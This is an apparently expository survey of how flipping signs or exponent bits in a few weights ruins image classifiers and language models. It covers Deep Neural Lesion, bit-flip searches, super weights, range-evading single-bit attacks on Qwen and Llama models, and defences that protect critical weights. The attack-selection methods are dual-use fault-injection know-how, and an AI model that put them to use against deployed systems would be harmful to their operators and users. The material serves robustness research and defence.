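A second flip in the same filter can undo some of the harm. With two flips, the example filter gives no response on any of the three patches, so it no longer detects false edges. (In Galil and colleagues' illustration, the filter with two flips still detects some edges.) The diagonal approximation misses this cancellation because it ignores interactions. On MobileNetV3-Large, another standard classifier, two flips removed 81.3% of the accuracy. Adding a third flip to a filter that already had one reduced the loss to 47.0%, while adding it to a different filter increased the loss to 94.0%.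 Galil and colleagues therefore allow at most one flip per filter, but flips in different filters can evidently cancel too. In one of their tests on EfficientNet-B4, seven flips removed 99.9% of the accuracy, eight removed only 9.2%, and ten again removed 99.9%.

### Upper limits on the spread

A standard bound limits how much an early error can grow. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. An error in the first layer's output can grow, by the network's final output, to at most its original size multiplied by the constants of all the later layers.

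This product is a worst case because a layer stretches differences by its full constant only in certain directions. An error reaches the bound only if it leaves each layer pointing in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. If 49 layers each have a constant of 1.2, the bound allows an error to grow about 7,600-fold. But if those layers shrink a particular error by 2% each on average, only 37% of it reaches the output. Both outcomes are consistent with the bound, so a large bound doesn't mean that an early flip will do more harm than a late one. Galil and colleagues offer the bound only as motivation and base their case for early layers on experiments.

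Bounds of this kind are more useful for proving that a change is harmless. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, show that any parameter change that alters the answer for a given picture must satisfy

size of change ≥ margin / (√2 × L)

The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes, and the margin is the top class's lead over the runner-up. L is a Lipschitz constant for the parameters, meaning the most that the logits can move for this picture per unit of change. Any change smaller than the right-hand side is guaranteed not to alter the answer.

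For the weights of a last layer, L is the Euclidean length of h, the list of numbers that the layer receives. The example apple has h1 = 1.4 and h2 = 0.3, so L is 1.43. Its margin over lemon is 1, so a change to the output weights must have a size of at least 0.49 to alter the answer. The smallest such change lowers apple's two weights by 0.34 and 0.07 and raises lemon's by the same amounts, which produces a tie. A larger change doesn't always alter the answer. Flipping the sign of the −0.5 weight that links h2 to apple is a change of size 1, about twice the threshold, but it raises the apple logit from 2 to 2.3, so the answer stays the same.

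Evans and Tanner also derive the exact smallest change to a single layer, if the later layers can be run backwards near the point in question. They use their results to find how far someone can compress a model without risk of activating a certain kind of backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only once compression alters the weights. Earlier, *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) gave worst-case bounds on the margins when one layer, several layers or all layers change, and proposed a way to train networks to withstand such changes.

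These guarantees suit small changes spread over many weights, as in compression, but offer much less protection against a well-chosen flip. Reversing the sign of a weight of 0.5 changes it by 1, and in a deep network L can be so large that only very small changes are guaranteed to be safe. Each guarantee also covers only one picture, so protecting accuracy on a whole test set means checking the margin of every picture in it.

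### From one exponent bit to a guided search

In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong and colleagues tested bit flips across a range of real networks. According to *SNIFF*, they found that most had at least one parameter in which flipping a single bit removes over 90% of the accuracy. Galil and colleagues add that the damage came from exponent bits in floating-point networks and that the study left out sign bits.

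In a quantised network, flipping a bit in a stored integer cannot make a weight enormous, so an attacker has to choose bits more carefully. Rakin, He and Fan addressed this case in *Bit-Flip Attack*, also in 2019. Their method runs the network on a batch of sample images and calculates which bits would raise the loss most if flipped. It flips the best candidate, recalculates with the damaged network and repeats. Because each choice takes the earlier flips into account, the method avoids much of the cancellation that the diagonal approximation misses. The method requires many runs of the network and some suitable images.

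Galil and colleagues report that this attack removed 99.7% of the accuracy of VGG-11, an older classifier, with 17 flips, and 99.8% of MobileNet-V2's with three. They report a 99.7% loss for ResNet-50 in two places, but give the number of flips as five in one and eleven in the other. By contrast, hundreds of random flips do little to the same kind of network, according to the summary of earlier work in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

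### Deep Neural Lesion

Galil and colleagues asked how much damage an attacker could do without images or a search. Their method, Deep Neural Lesion, assumes only that the attacker can write to the stored parameters. The basic version reverses the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers, at most one per filter, without running the network. A second version runs the network once, on random noise, and also scores each weight by how strongly it affects the outputs. This run partly makes up for the missing curvature.

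They tested both versions on 48 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They report damage as the share of the original accuracy lost. The two sign flips that removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy took it from about 80% to about 0.2%, and one flip removed 99.4%. Both figures come from the version that runs the network once, although the paper's title describes the damage as "Without Data or Optimization". In the same results, two flips chosen by the version that never runs the network removed only 6.6%.

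Galil and colleagues report that 43 of the 48 models lost more than 60% of their accuracy after ten flips, but their detailed results list 42 for each version of the attack. The missing model may be ResNet-50. For eight flips with the basic version, one table gives that network's loss as 99.7% and another gives 40.8%, and the higher figure would bring the count to 43. The discrepancy is larger for Inception-V3, where two flips reduce accuracy by 99.8% in one table and 2.0% in another. These conflicts don't change the broad pattern, but they make comparisons of exactly how many flips each attack needs less reliable.

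Three models, EfficientNet-B7, ResNet-152 and EfficientNetV2-L, kept more than 60% of their accuracy against both versions. Each is the largest tested member of its family, which suggests that size might help in some designs. However, Galil and colleagues see no clear link between size and vulnerability, and some large models, such as EfficientNet-B6, collapsed.

The clearest evidence about the effect of a weight's position comes from ShuffleNetV2, a small classifier whose largest weights are in its later layers. Galil and colleagues flipped the largest weights within different parts of the network and measured how much accuracy it lost.

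| Part of the network | 1 flip | 2 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.13% | 0.15% | 0.39% |
| First 10 layers | 93.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| First layer only | 59.5% | 53.7% | 88.5% |
| Last 10 layers | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Changing the largest weights in the whole network did almost no damage, because those weights were in the later layers. Changing smaller weights in the first ten layers did hundreds of times more damage, so size alone does not explain the effect. We would expect this from the formula 2θ²H if curvature is much higher in the early layers.

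The effect of the type of bit is less predictable. Galil and colleagues compared ten sign flips with ten flips of the top exponent bit on 11 image models, and neither was always worse. On EfficientNet-B0, the sign flips removed 95.8% of the accuracy and the exponent flips 37.4%, while on ResNet-18 the sign flips removed 70.6% and the exponent flips 99.9%. Exponent flips may sometimes do less harm because the top exponent bit is already 1 in a weight of 2 or more, so flipping it shrinks the weight almost to zero. This amounts to deleting the weight, which has a quarter of the estimated effect of flipping its sign.

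The damage also affects systems built on a classifier. Programs that locate objects in a picture often use a classifier's early and middle layers, called the backbone, followed by layers that draw boxes or outlines. Galil and colleagues flipped signs only in the backbone and tested on COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the program finds the right objects in the right places.

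| System | Measure | Original | 1 flip | 2 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | Boxes | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | Outlines | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 backbone | Boxes | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8-seg | Boxes | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The failures vary. In one picture of a dog, Mask R-CNN still drew an accurate outline after a single flip but gave the dog the wrong label. A person who looked only at the outlines might think the system was working. YOLOv8-seg missed the dog and reported a bird on its tail.

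### Breaking a model on purpose

A model's owner can make a stolen file useless by changing a few critical weights. In *NNSplitter*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023) changed 275 of the more than 11 million weights in a ResNet-18 network. The altered file still loads and runs, but its accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs fell to 10%, the same as guessing. The owner keeps the positions and original values of the 275 weights in a protected area of the device's processor, so a thief who copies the main file gets only the damaged network. For authorised users, the protected area corrects the errors layer by layer.

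Protected memory is scarce, so Zhou and colleagues wanted to store as little as possible. They altered only weights whose original values were close to one constant, so they could restore the network by setting all of those weights to a single number. They chose which filters to alter with a trial-and-error search, guided by how much accuracy fell. They also kept the new values within the network's normal range and spread them over several layers, so a thief could not easily spot them or repair them with further training.

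Because of these limits, the attack on their own model needed hundreds of changes rather than one or two. But it also shows that neither the original weight nor its replacement has to be unusually large. A scan of the file for extreme values would find nothing, even though the network's predictions would be no better than chance.

### Does guarding the critical weights work?

If a few weights account for most of the risk, protecting them should remove most of it. Galil and colleagues suggest storing extra copies of these weights' sign bits and taking a majority vote, or using an error-correcting code (ECC), which adds spare bits that let hardware detect or repair a small number of flips. To test this, they used Deep Neural Lesion to choose which weights to protect, then applied Rakin's attack with up to ten flips. The table gives the average share of accuracy lost.

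| Model | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

For the first three models, this supports the idea that changes to a small set of weights cause most of the harm. On ResNet-50, protecting 250 weights more than halved the damage. MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.3% of its accuracy with 1% of its weights protected, although Galil and colleagues conclude that this much protection defeats the attack on every model they tried. MobileNet-V2 may have more critical weights, or the selection may have missed some of them.

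The choice of weights to protect matters more than the number. In a separate test with 100,000 random sign flips on 16 especially fragile networks, protecting the largest 1% of weights helped considerably, while protecting a random 20% barely helped. Some defences that use fewer resources fail completely. One proposal multiplies every stored weight by a constant and divides by it when the network runs, which shrinks any error of fixed size. This doesn't correct a sign flip, because −cθ divided by c is still −θ.

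An attacker who knows about the protection, however, can look for other weights. Galil and colleagues do not state whether the attack in their first test could do this, but Gao and colleagues focused on this in their test. They studied vision-language-action models with weights stored as 8-bit integers. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In an unprotected model, three chosen bit flips cut success at simulated tasks from 88% to 0% over 50 trials. The researchers then protected some of the weights and repeated the search without them.

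In one model, protecting only the action head, the final part that outputs the movements, did not help. The new search chose weights in layer 1, one of the model's earliest layers, and three flips were still enough to push the movements far off course. Protecting both the action head and layer 1, which together hold 5.3% of the weights, raised the number of flips needed to 100. Extending protection from layer 1 to the first six layers, over 20% of the weights, did not raise it further.

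Gao and colleagues also measured how often the robot completed its simulated tasks. Without any flips, it succeeded 90% of the time. With only layer 1 protected, which holds 3.1% of the weights, it still succeeded 80% of the time after three flips and 60% after 100, even though the new search targeted several later layers. When they instead protected about the same number of randomly chosen weights, success fell to 10% after three flips. Selective protection therefore worked for this model, in that the attacker did less damage even with far more flips.

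Protecting a small set of weights did not work for π0, a model of a different design that builds each movement through a series of small corrections. Its most damaging flips were mostly in the final layer of the part that generates movements, rather than in an early layer. Protecting 14% of that part failed because the new search found enough damaging weights elsewhere. However, π0 was harder to break even without protection, and needed about 100 flips. When a weakness is spread over many weights, exploiting it takes more flips, but there is no small set of weights to protect.

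These robot experiments expose a limit of choosing weights by size. Flipping 100 weights chosen for their size hardly changed the movements, whereas three flips chosen by their calculated effect changed them drastically. The integer format offers a likely explanation. In two's complement, flipping the top bit moves every stored integer by exactly 128 steps, whether it was 5 or 100. With a scale of s, the second-order estimate becomes ½ × (128s)² × H, and the size of the individual weight drops out. (Gao and colleagues did not confine this test to early layers, which may also have weakened it.)

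For the same reason, one of Galil and colleagues' comparisons is hard to interpret. They present it as covering 8-bit versions of ImageNet classifiers, but its figures match those they give for full-precision models. Their procedure also reverses each chosen weight's sign, and they describe a dedicated sign bit only for floating-point formats. In an 8-bit two's complement integer, changing 5 to −5 takes seven bit flips.

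Protecting every weight would leave the attacker no unprotected weights to change, but it would require memory for check bytes and time to verify them. Gao and colleagues estimate that one check byte for every eight bytes of weights would add about 0.9 gigabytes to an 8-bit model with 7 billion parameters.

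## Why can one changed number make a language model fail?

Setting a single weight to zero can make a language model with 7 billion parameters produce gibberish. That weight creates one unusually large number early in the network, and the later layers depend on that number. Very few weights are this indispensable. A bit flip can also ruin a model by creating a huge number where there should be none, and the output may look equally meaningless. Flipping an exponent bit can do this almost anywhere in the network.

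### How a language model produces a token

A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers. In Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, the list has 4,096 entries. Numbers like these, which a network computes while it runs, are called activations. Each layer reads the list, computes a correction and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, a large number from an early layer stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

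As *House of Cards* (2024) describes, each layer contains an attention module and a feed-forward module, along with normalisation steps that rescale the list.

Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. An attention module computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each earlier one. It scores how well the query matches each key, uses softmax to turn the scores into proportions that sum to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions.

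The feed-forward module works on each token separately. In Llama-7B, it expands each token's list of 4,096 numbers to 11,008, then shrinks it back to 4,096 using a table of weights called the down-projection. Each of the 4,096 results is a sum of 11,008 products.

After the last layer, the model computes logits from the newest token's list of numbers. The program picks the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It usually keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them, so an error in them can affect the whole answer.

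### How one weight creates an outlier

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-7B depends heavily on one weight in layer 2, counting from 0. The weight is in the down-projection and links input 7,003 to output 3,968. Both the weight and its input are unusually large, so their product dominates the sum:

output 3,968 ≈ weight(3,968, 7,003) × input 7,003

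Yu and colleagues call this weight a super weight and the large activation it produces a super activation. The super activation stays in the residual stream through the later layers, with the same position and magnitude for every prompt.

Other researchers had already found the large numbers but had not traced them to single weights. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that a few activations can be 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear only in entries 1,415 and 2,533 of a token's list of activations, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. The super weight that Yu and colleagues later found in that model feeds entry 2,533. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the large activations appear abruptly in one layer.

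The normalisation step helps explain why one number can matter so much. In Llama models, it divides every entry in a list by the list's typical size (the square root of the average squared entry), then multiplies each result by a learned scaling factor. The table shows the division for an invented list of four numbers.

| Case | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| One token, with the outlier | 1, −1, 2, 40 | 0.05, −0.05, 0.10, 2.00 |
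| A different token, same outlier | 3, 2, −1, 40 | 0.15, 0.10, −0.05, 1.99 |
| First token, outlier cut by 75% | 1, −1, 2, 10 | 0.19, −0.19, 0.39, 1.94 |
| First token, no outlier | 1, −1, 2, 0 | 0.82, −0.82, 1.63, 0 |

With the outlier present, the two tokens' vectors are almost the same after normalisation, although their other entries differ. Later layers therefore compute nearly the same key and value for that token in every text.

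Sun and colleagues found that later tokens direct most of their attention to the tokens with massive activations. These tokens are often called attention sinks. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) explains that the sinks' values add nearly the same numbers to every token's list, which has the same effect as a bias. Llama-7B has no biases in its file, so the super weight helps the model create one as it runs.

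### What happens without the super weight

Yu and colleagues set the super weight in Llama-7B to zero, then measured the model's perplexity and its average accuracy on seven tests of language and reasoning. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Average accuracy |
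|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Super weight set to zero, super activation restored | 721 | 50.1% |

Some of those 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, but removing all of them lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Yu and colleagues describe the accuracy without the super weight as guessing, which is roughly right, since guessing would average about 29% on these seven tests. The clearest drop was on LAMBADA, from 73.5% to 0.5%. In that test, the model must supply the missing last word of a passage without being given options.

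Removing the super weight shifts probability from meaningful words to common words and punctuation. Across 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose fivefold and that of a comma tenfold. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. The damaged model's top choice was "the", at 9.0%.

The super activation accounts for only part of the damage. Yu and colleagues report that setting the weight to zero reduced the activation by 75%, and that restoring the activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The true share may be lower, because two of the restored model's seven test scores may have been copied by mistake. They match the original model's scores to two decimal places, while the other five are far below. The weight also acts on every other token, and restoring one activation doesn't repair those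 effects.

Increasing the super weight does much less harm than removing it. Yu and colleagues multiplied it by factors of up to 3, and some increases improved accuracy very slightly.

Earlier models showed a similar dependence on a few weights. *BERT Busters* (2021) tested models related to BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. Zeroing a few outlier weights in the normalisation steps badly damaged the predictions, but zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

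### Which models have super weights?

Yu and colleagues list the positions of super weights in nine models. Most of the models had three or fewer, and Phi-3-mini had the highest number, six. They report that super weights are always in the down-projection of an early layer, although one of the four they list for OLMo-7B is in layer 24 of 32. Training a model to follow instructions did not move them.

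Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion experiment on ten models. In five, they deleted weights at positions published by Yu and colleagues, and all five models collapsed. In the other five, they zeroed the two largest down-projection weights, which had no measurable effect.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
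|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2, published | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2, published | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6, published | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1, published | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3, published | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2, largest | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2, largest | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
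| Llama-3.2-1B | 2, largest | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2, largest | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2, largest | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, mostly with four options, so guessing gets about 25%. OLMo-7B answered 60.5% correctly even though its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold. The test only compares the probabilities of a few fixed answers, so the right one can still rank highest when the model can no longer write a sentence. Multiple-choice scores can understate this kind of damage.

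The experiment shows that size alone does not identify a super weight. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B had a magnitude of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet deleting them had no effect. A weight is multiplied by its input, so even a very large weight contributes almost nothing if its input is always near zero. To find a super weight, Yu and colleagues run the model on a prompt and look for a down-projection with a spike in both its inputs and its outputs. The positions of the two spikes identify the weight.

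Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse does not happen in all language models. Their results don't establish this, because they used different methods to choose the weights in the two groups of models. The second group may have super weights that are not among the largest. To test whether these models lack super weights, someone would need to search them for activation spikes and zero the weights responsible.

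It may also be possible to find super weights without running the model, by comparing each weight with the others that multiply the same input. These weights form a column, and *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) looks for columns in which the largest weight is at least 1,000 times the median. This rule recovered the published positions of the super weights in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B.

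In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) scored each weight by multiplying its value by the slope of the loss. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models in the second group, zeroing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores brought results close to zero on most of their coding, mathematics and common-sense tests. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by value or slope alone did far less damage. So Llama-3.2-3B does depend on a small set of weights, but that set contains far more than one.

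*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the strongest outlier channel (one entry in the list of numbers that represents each token) from Llama-3.1-8B reduced its accuracy only a little. The same change made LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in text over several passes, repeat itself endlessly. In LLaDA-8B, a single channel dominates at every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top five channels are similar in size and the largest one changes from layer to layer, so the model may rely less on any one of them.

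Subramanian and colleagues also found that moderate changes can break a model. Training only 100 highly ranked weights in OLMo-1B lowered its accuracy on ARC-Easy from 60.7% to 25.3%, while training 4,096 randomly chosen down-projection weights raised it to 64.2%. About a third of the changes to the highly ranked weights exceeded 10% of the original value, and the largest was about 31%.

### Huge values from a single exponent flip

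An exponent flip can break a model even if the original weight was unimportant. Flipping the top exponent bit can make an ordinary weight enormous, as with the fruit classifier's lemon weight. Unless the weight's input is zero, their product is also enormous and can enter the residual stream.

In the invented list above, replacing the third number with a million would make it about 2 after normalisation and shrink the others to almost zero. Later layers would lose nearly all the information about that token. If the number were larger still, its square, which is computed during normalisation, could exceed the largest value FP32 can hold, and the result may be a list of zeros or NaN values.

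A healthy model also has outliers, but they appear at a few fixed tokens and in a few fixed entries, and the later layers learned to use them during training. A flipped weight can create an outlier in a different entry and at every token.

Galil and colleagues tested exponent flips on three language models trained to reason step by step: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron Nano 8B. Flipping one top exponent bit in the first five layers reduced all three to 0% accuracy on 50 mathematics questions. Both versions of Deep Neural Lesion had this effect, including the one that never runs the model. Careful targeting is often unnecessary, as even a random exponent flip reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%.

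### Single flips within the normal range

A check for weights far outside their layer's usual range could catch many exponent flips. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) introduces an attack that passes this check by considering only flips that keep the weight between the smallest and largest original weights in its layer.

For example, in a layer whose weights range from −1 to 1, the search rejects the exponent flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768 but allows the sign flip to −0.5. It scores each weight by multiplying the slope of the loss by the largest allowed change, then tests the 100 best candidates on the model.

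The attacker needs full access to the model and some sample questions. Guo and colleagues used 200 examples to calculate the slopes and 100 to measure accuracy. A shortcut let them skip most weights, so for Qwen3-14B they scored 15,569 instead of 14.8 billion. The search took about 12 minutes for Qwen3-1.7B and 18 minutes for Qwen3-14B on one data-centre graphics processor.

Guo and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects, and SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. In BF16, flipping one bit reduced every model's score to 0% on both, well below the 25% and 50% expected from guessing, respectively. They counted an answer as correct only if the model's output matched it exactly, so the zero scores suggest that the models had stopped giving usable answers.

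Flips chosen using MMLU also damaged other skills. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they reduced accuracy to 0% on SST-2 and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On ARC-Easy, the two models kept 32% and 41% accuracy, respectively.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Guo and colleagues found 52 different flips that could each push MMLU accuracy below random guessing. Many were in the down-projection of layer 1. When they excluded that down-projection from the search, they still found 18, mostly in the down-projection of layer 0. Subramanian and colleagues found no effect from deleting the model's two largest down-projection weights, so their ranking missed the critical parameters that Guo and colleagues found. These flips don't prove that the model has super weights, because a flip can add a harmful value as well as remove a useful one.

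The structure of the down-projection suggests how an ordinary-looking weight could do so much harm, though Guo and colleagues don't trace the mechanism. The large input to a super weight is also multiplied by thousands of other weights in the same column, most of them close to zero. If one of these weights is 0.002 in BF16, flipping one of its middle exponent bits multiplies it by 256 and gives about 0.5, which may be a normal value for the layer. Multiplying that by the large input would create a new outlier in the wrong entry of the residual stream.

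### Single flips in GGUF files

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, looked for critical bits in quantised Qwen and DeepSeek models stored as GGUF files. They first estimated how much flipping each bit would change the next-token probabilities, and kept the most sensitive 0.01%. They then used the slope of the loss and 100 test prompts to narrow these to about 1,000. Finally, they ranked the remaining bits for three kinds of failure (false statements, poor reasoning and harmful answers) and kept the top five for each.

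Yan and colleagues report that flipping one bit can reduce a model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. They also compared groups of bits chosen to produce harmful answers with groups of random bits. Average accuracy was 5.2% for the chosen bits and 57.3% for the random ones.

Bit flips in the model file's header or metadata left the model unable to run, whereas flips in the tensor values left it running with lower accuracy.

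| Part of the model | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 24.3% | 89.2 |
| Token embeddings (the initial list for each token) | 38.1% | 58.3 |
| Attention | 29.3% | 75.4 |
| Feed-forward | 18.3% | 34.1 |

These averages are weak evidence about single flips. Yan and colleagues say their tests used "500-bit flip units", but it is unclear how many bits they changed at once. Their text also attributes the highest rate of poor reasoning to the output layer, while their table gives that figure for the feed-forward part. Guo's results make it plausible that one bit can disable a quantised model, but these figures don't reliably show which parts are most fragile.

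### Two sign flips in different experts

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small feed-forward modules, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Because each expert handles only some of the tokens, we might expect damage to one or two experts to have a limited effect.

Galil and colleagues flipped the signs of two down-projection weights in a mixture-of-experts language model, one in expert 68 of layer 1 and one in expert 82 of layer 3. Accuracy on 50 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 78% to 0%, and the model wrote the same introductory sentence over and over.

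The table gives the number of sign flips and the share of the original accuracy lost, for each version of the attack.

| Model (original accuracy) | Layers searched | Never runs the model | Runs the model once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (78%) | First 5 | 2 flips, 100% | 4 flips, 100% |
| Qwen3-4B (86%) | First 5 | 30 flips, 2.3% | 28 flips, 95.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (86%) | All | 14 flips, 100% | 4 flips, 95.3% |
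| Nemotron Nano 8B (94%) | First 5 | 32 flips, 100% | 17 flips, 100% |

In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, an article on the website of the company Ceramic, Wesel (2025) searched several mixture-of-experts models for super weights. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, he found them in expert 68 of layer 1, expert 92 of layer 2 and expert 82 of layer 3. Two of these are the experts that Galil and colleagues damaged. They had picked the largest weights in the first five layers, so in this model, choosing by size probably led them to the super weights. Reversing a super weight's sign could also leave the later layers with a large value with the wrong sign.

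Attention can spread the damage to tokens that never pass through a damaged expert. The model processes the whole prompt before it generates any output. If the router sends even one prompt token to the damaged expert, that token's entry in the residual stream is wrong, and later layers compute wrong keys and values from it. Attention can then carry the error to every later token. If the damaged token normally receives most of the attention, nearly all later tokens will be affected.

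Galil and colleagues observed this pattern after a single exponent-bit flip in one expert. The model used that expert while processing the prompt but not while generating the first several tokens of its answer, yet those tokens were still gibberish.

Generation then adds a second source of error, because each wrong token feeds into the next prediction and can lead to more mistakes or a loop. Models that only classify text can also be fragile. Galil and colleagues attacked BERT and two related classifiers, which lost between 70% and 83% of their accuracy, averaged over the first ten attack settings.

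### Size, number formats and mixtures of experts

A larger model is not necessarily safer from a well-chosen flip. Qwen3-30B-A3B collapsed after two sign flips, while the smaller Qwen3-4B took at least four. In tests using BF16 and MMLU, Guo and colleagues found 53 critical flips in Qwen3-1.7B, 15 in Qwen3-4B, 38 in Qwen3-8B and 40 in Qwen3-14B. These counts don't rise or fall steadily with model size, and they are minimums because the search tested only 100 candidates at a time.

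Yan and colleagues reach a different conclusion, but they tested far more flips. After 5,000 flips, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had an accuracy of 4.8%, compared with 58.4% for one with 70 billion. The results may be compatible. The same number of flips affects a smaller share of a larger model, but size doesn't protect the model if one flip hits a critical parameter.

Quantised models seem somewhat harder to break with one flip. When Guo and colleagues attacked only the 8-bit integers, one flip broke the model in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three tests took three, five and seven flips. The quantisation software they used leaves some small tensors, such as the normalisation weights, in floating point. When the attack could also change those, one flip was enough in every test.

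Quantisation can also damage super weights without any bit flips. Suppose most weights in a group are below 0.05 but one is 2. An 8-bit format covering this range needs steps of about 0.016, so it rounds every weight below 0.008 to zero. Reducing the 2 would preserve the other weights but weaken the super weight. Yu and colleagues avoid this by reducing the outliers, quantising the group and then restoring the super weight in 16-bit format. *Float8@2bits* (2026) reports that skipping the layers with super weights during compression restored the performance of models compressed to 8-bit integers.

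Findings also differ on which kinds of flip are dangerous and where the critical weights are. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 500 sign flips left Qwen-1.8B with 94% accuracy on SST-2, whereas Galil and colleagues needed only two to disable Qwen3-30B-A3B. The two experiments used different models, tests and ways of choosing weights. The critical weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are mostly in the first two layers, but those in Gemma3-12B are concentrated in layers 11 to 17. Most of the weights that Datta and colleagues selected are in the last layers.

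The scoring method may explain part of this difference. Datta's score is a first-order estimate of how much deleting a weight would raise the loss. By that estimate, deleting the weights with the most negative scores should improve the model, but doing so also made it collapse. The score can evidently identify sensitive weights even when it wrongly predicts whether the loss will rise or fall.

It is unclear how common super weights are in mixture-of-experts models. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that many openly available models have a few crucial experts. Wesel found activation spikes in every model he tested, but only the Qwen3 model stopped writing coherent text when he deleted the weights that seemed to cause the spikes. An expert could be essential without depending on any single weight, which would fit both findings.

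Wesel suggests that the way Qwen3's developers trained its router may have let experts become more specialised, so that fewer of them store the same information. He did not test this, because it would require training large models from scratch.

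## How much harm does random, scattered corruption do?

Random corruption usually does far less harm than the same number of bit flips chosen by an attacker. Occasionally, though, a random flip hits a critical parameter and ruins the model. These two facts have led to two seemingly conflicting views of large networks.

One view is that large networks tolerate random errors because they have so many parameters. Each unit adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and independent errors in those products partly cancel. If 10,000 products are each off by 0.01 in a random direction, their sum is typically off by about 1, whereas it would be off by 100 if all the errors had the same sign. Many errors also land in weights the network barely needs, which is why people can delete or round so many weights with little loss.

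On the second view, large networks are fragile because a few parameters, such as super weights, matter so much that one wrong value outweighs everything else. Testing 100 randomly damaged copies of a model without seeing a failure does not rule out a collapse that happens once in 1,000 copies.

Both views can be right, because the first is about average harm and the second is about worst-case harm. Suppose 1,000 copies of a classifier with 80% accuracy each have one random flip. If accuracy stays at 80% in 999 copies and falls to 0% in the other, the average loss is 0.08 percentage points, but the worst loss is 80 points.

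### The chance of hitting a critical bit

Suppose a model's parameters occupy N bits, and flipping any one of K critical bits is enough to ruin the model. A random flip misses all the critical bits with probability 1 − K/N, and n independent flips all miss with probability (1 − K/N)^n. So

P(at least one critical flip) = 1 − (1 − K/N)^n

A model with 8 billion parameters in BF16 has 128 billion bits. The table gives the chance of ruin for four possible values of K.

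| Critical bits | 1 flip | 1,000 flips | 1 million flips | Flips for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000000008% | 0.000008% | 0.008% | about 9 billion |
| 10,000 | 0.000008% | 0.008% | 7.5% | about 9 million |
| 10 million | 0.008% | 7.5% | almost 100% | about 9,000 |
| 8 billion (every top exponent bit) | 6.25% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 11 |

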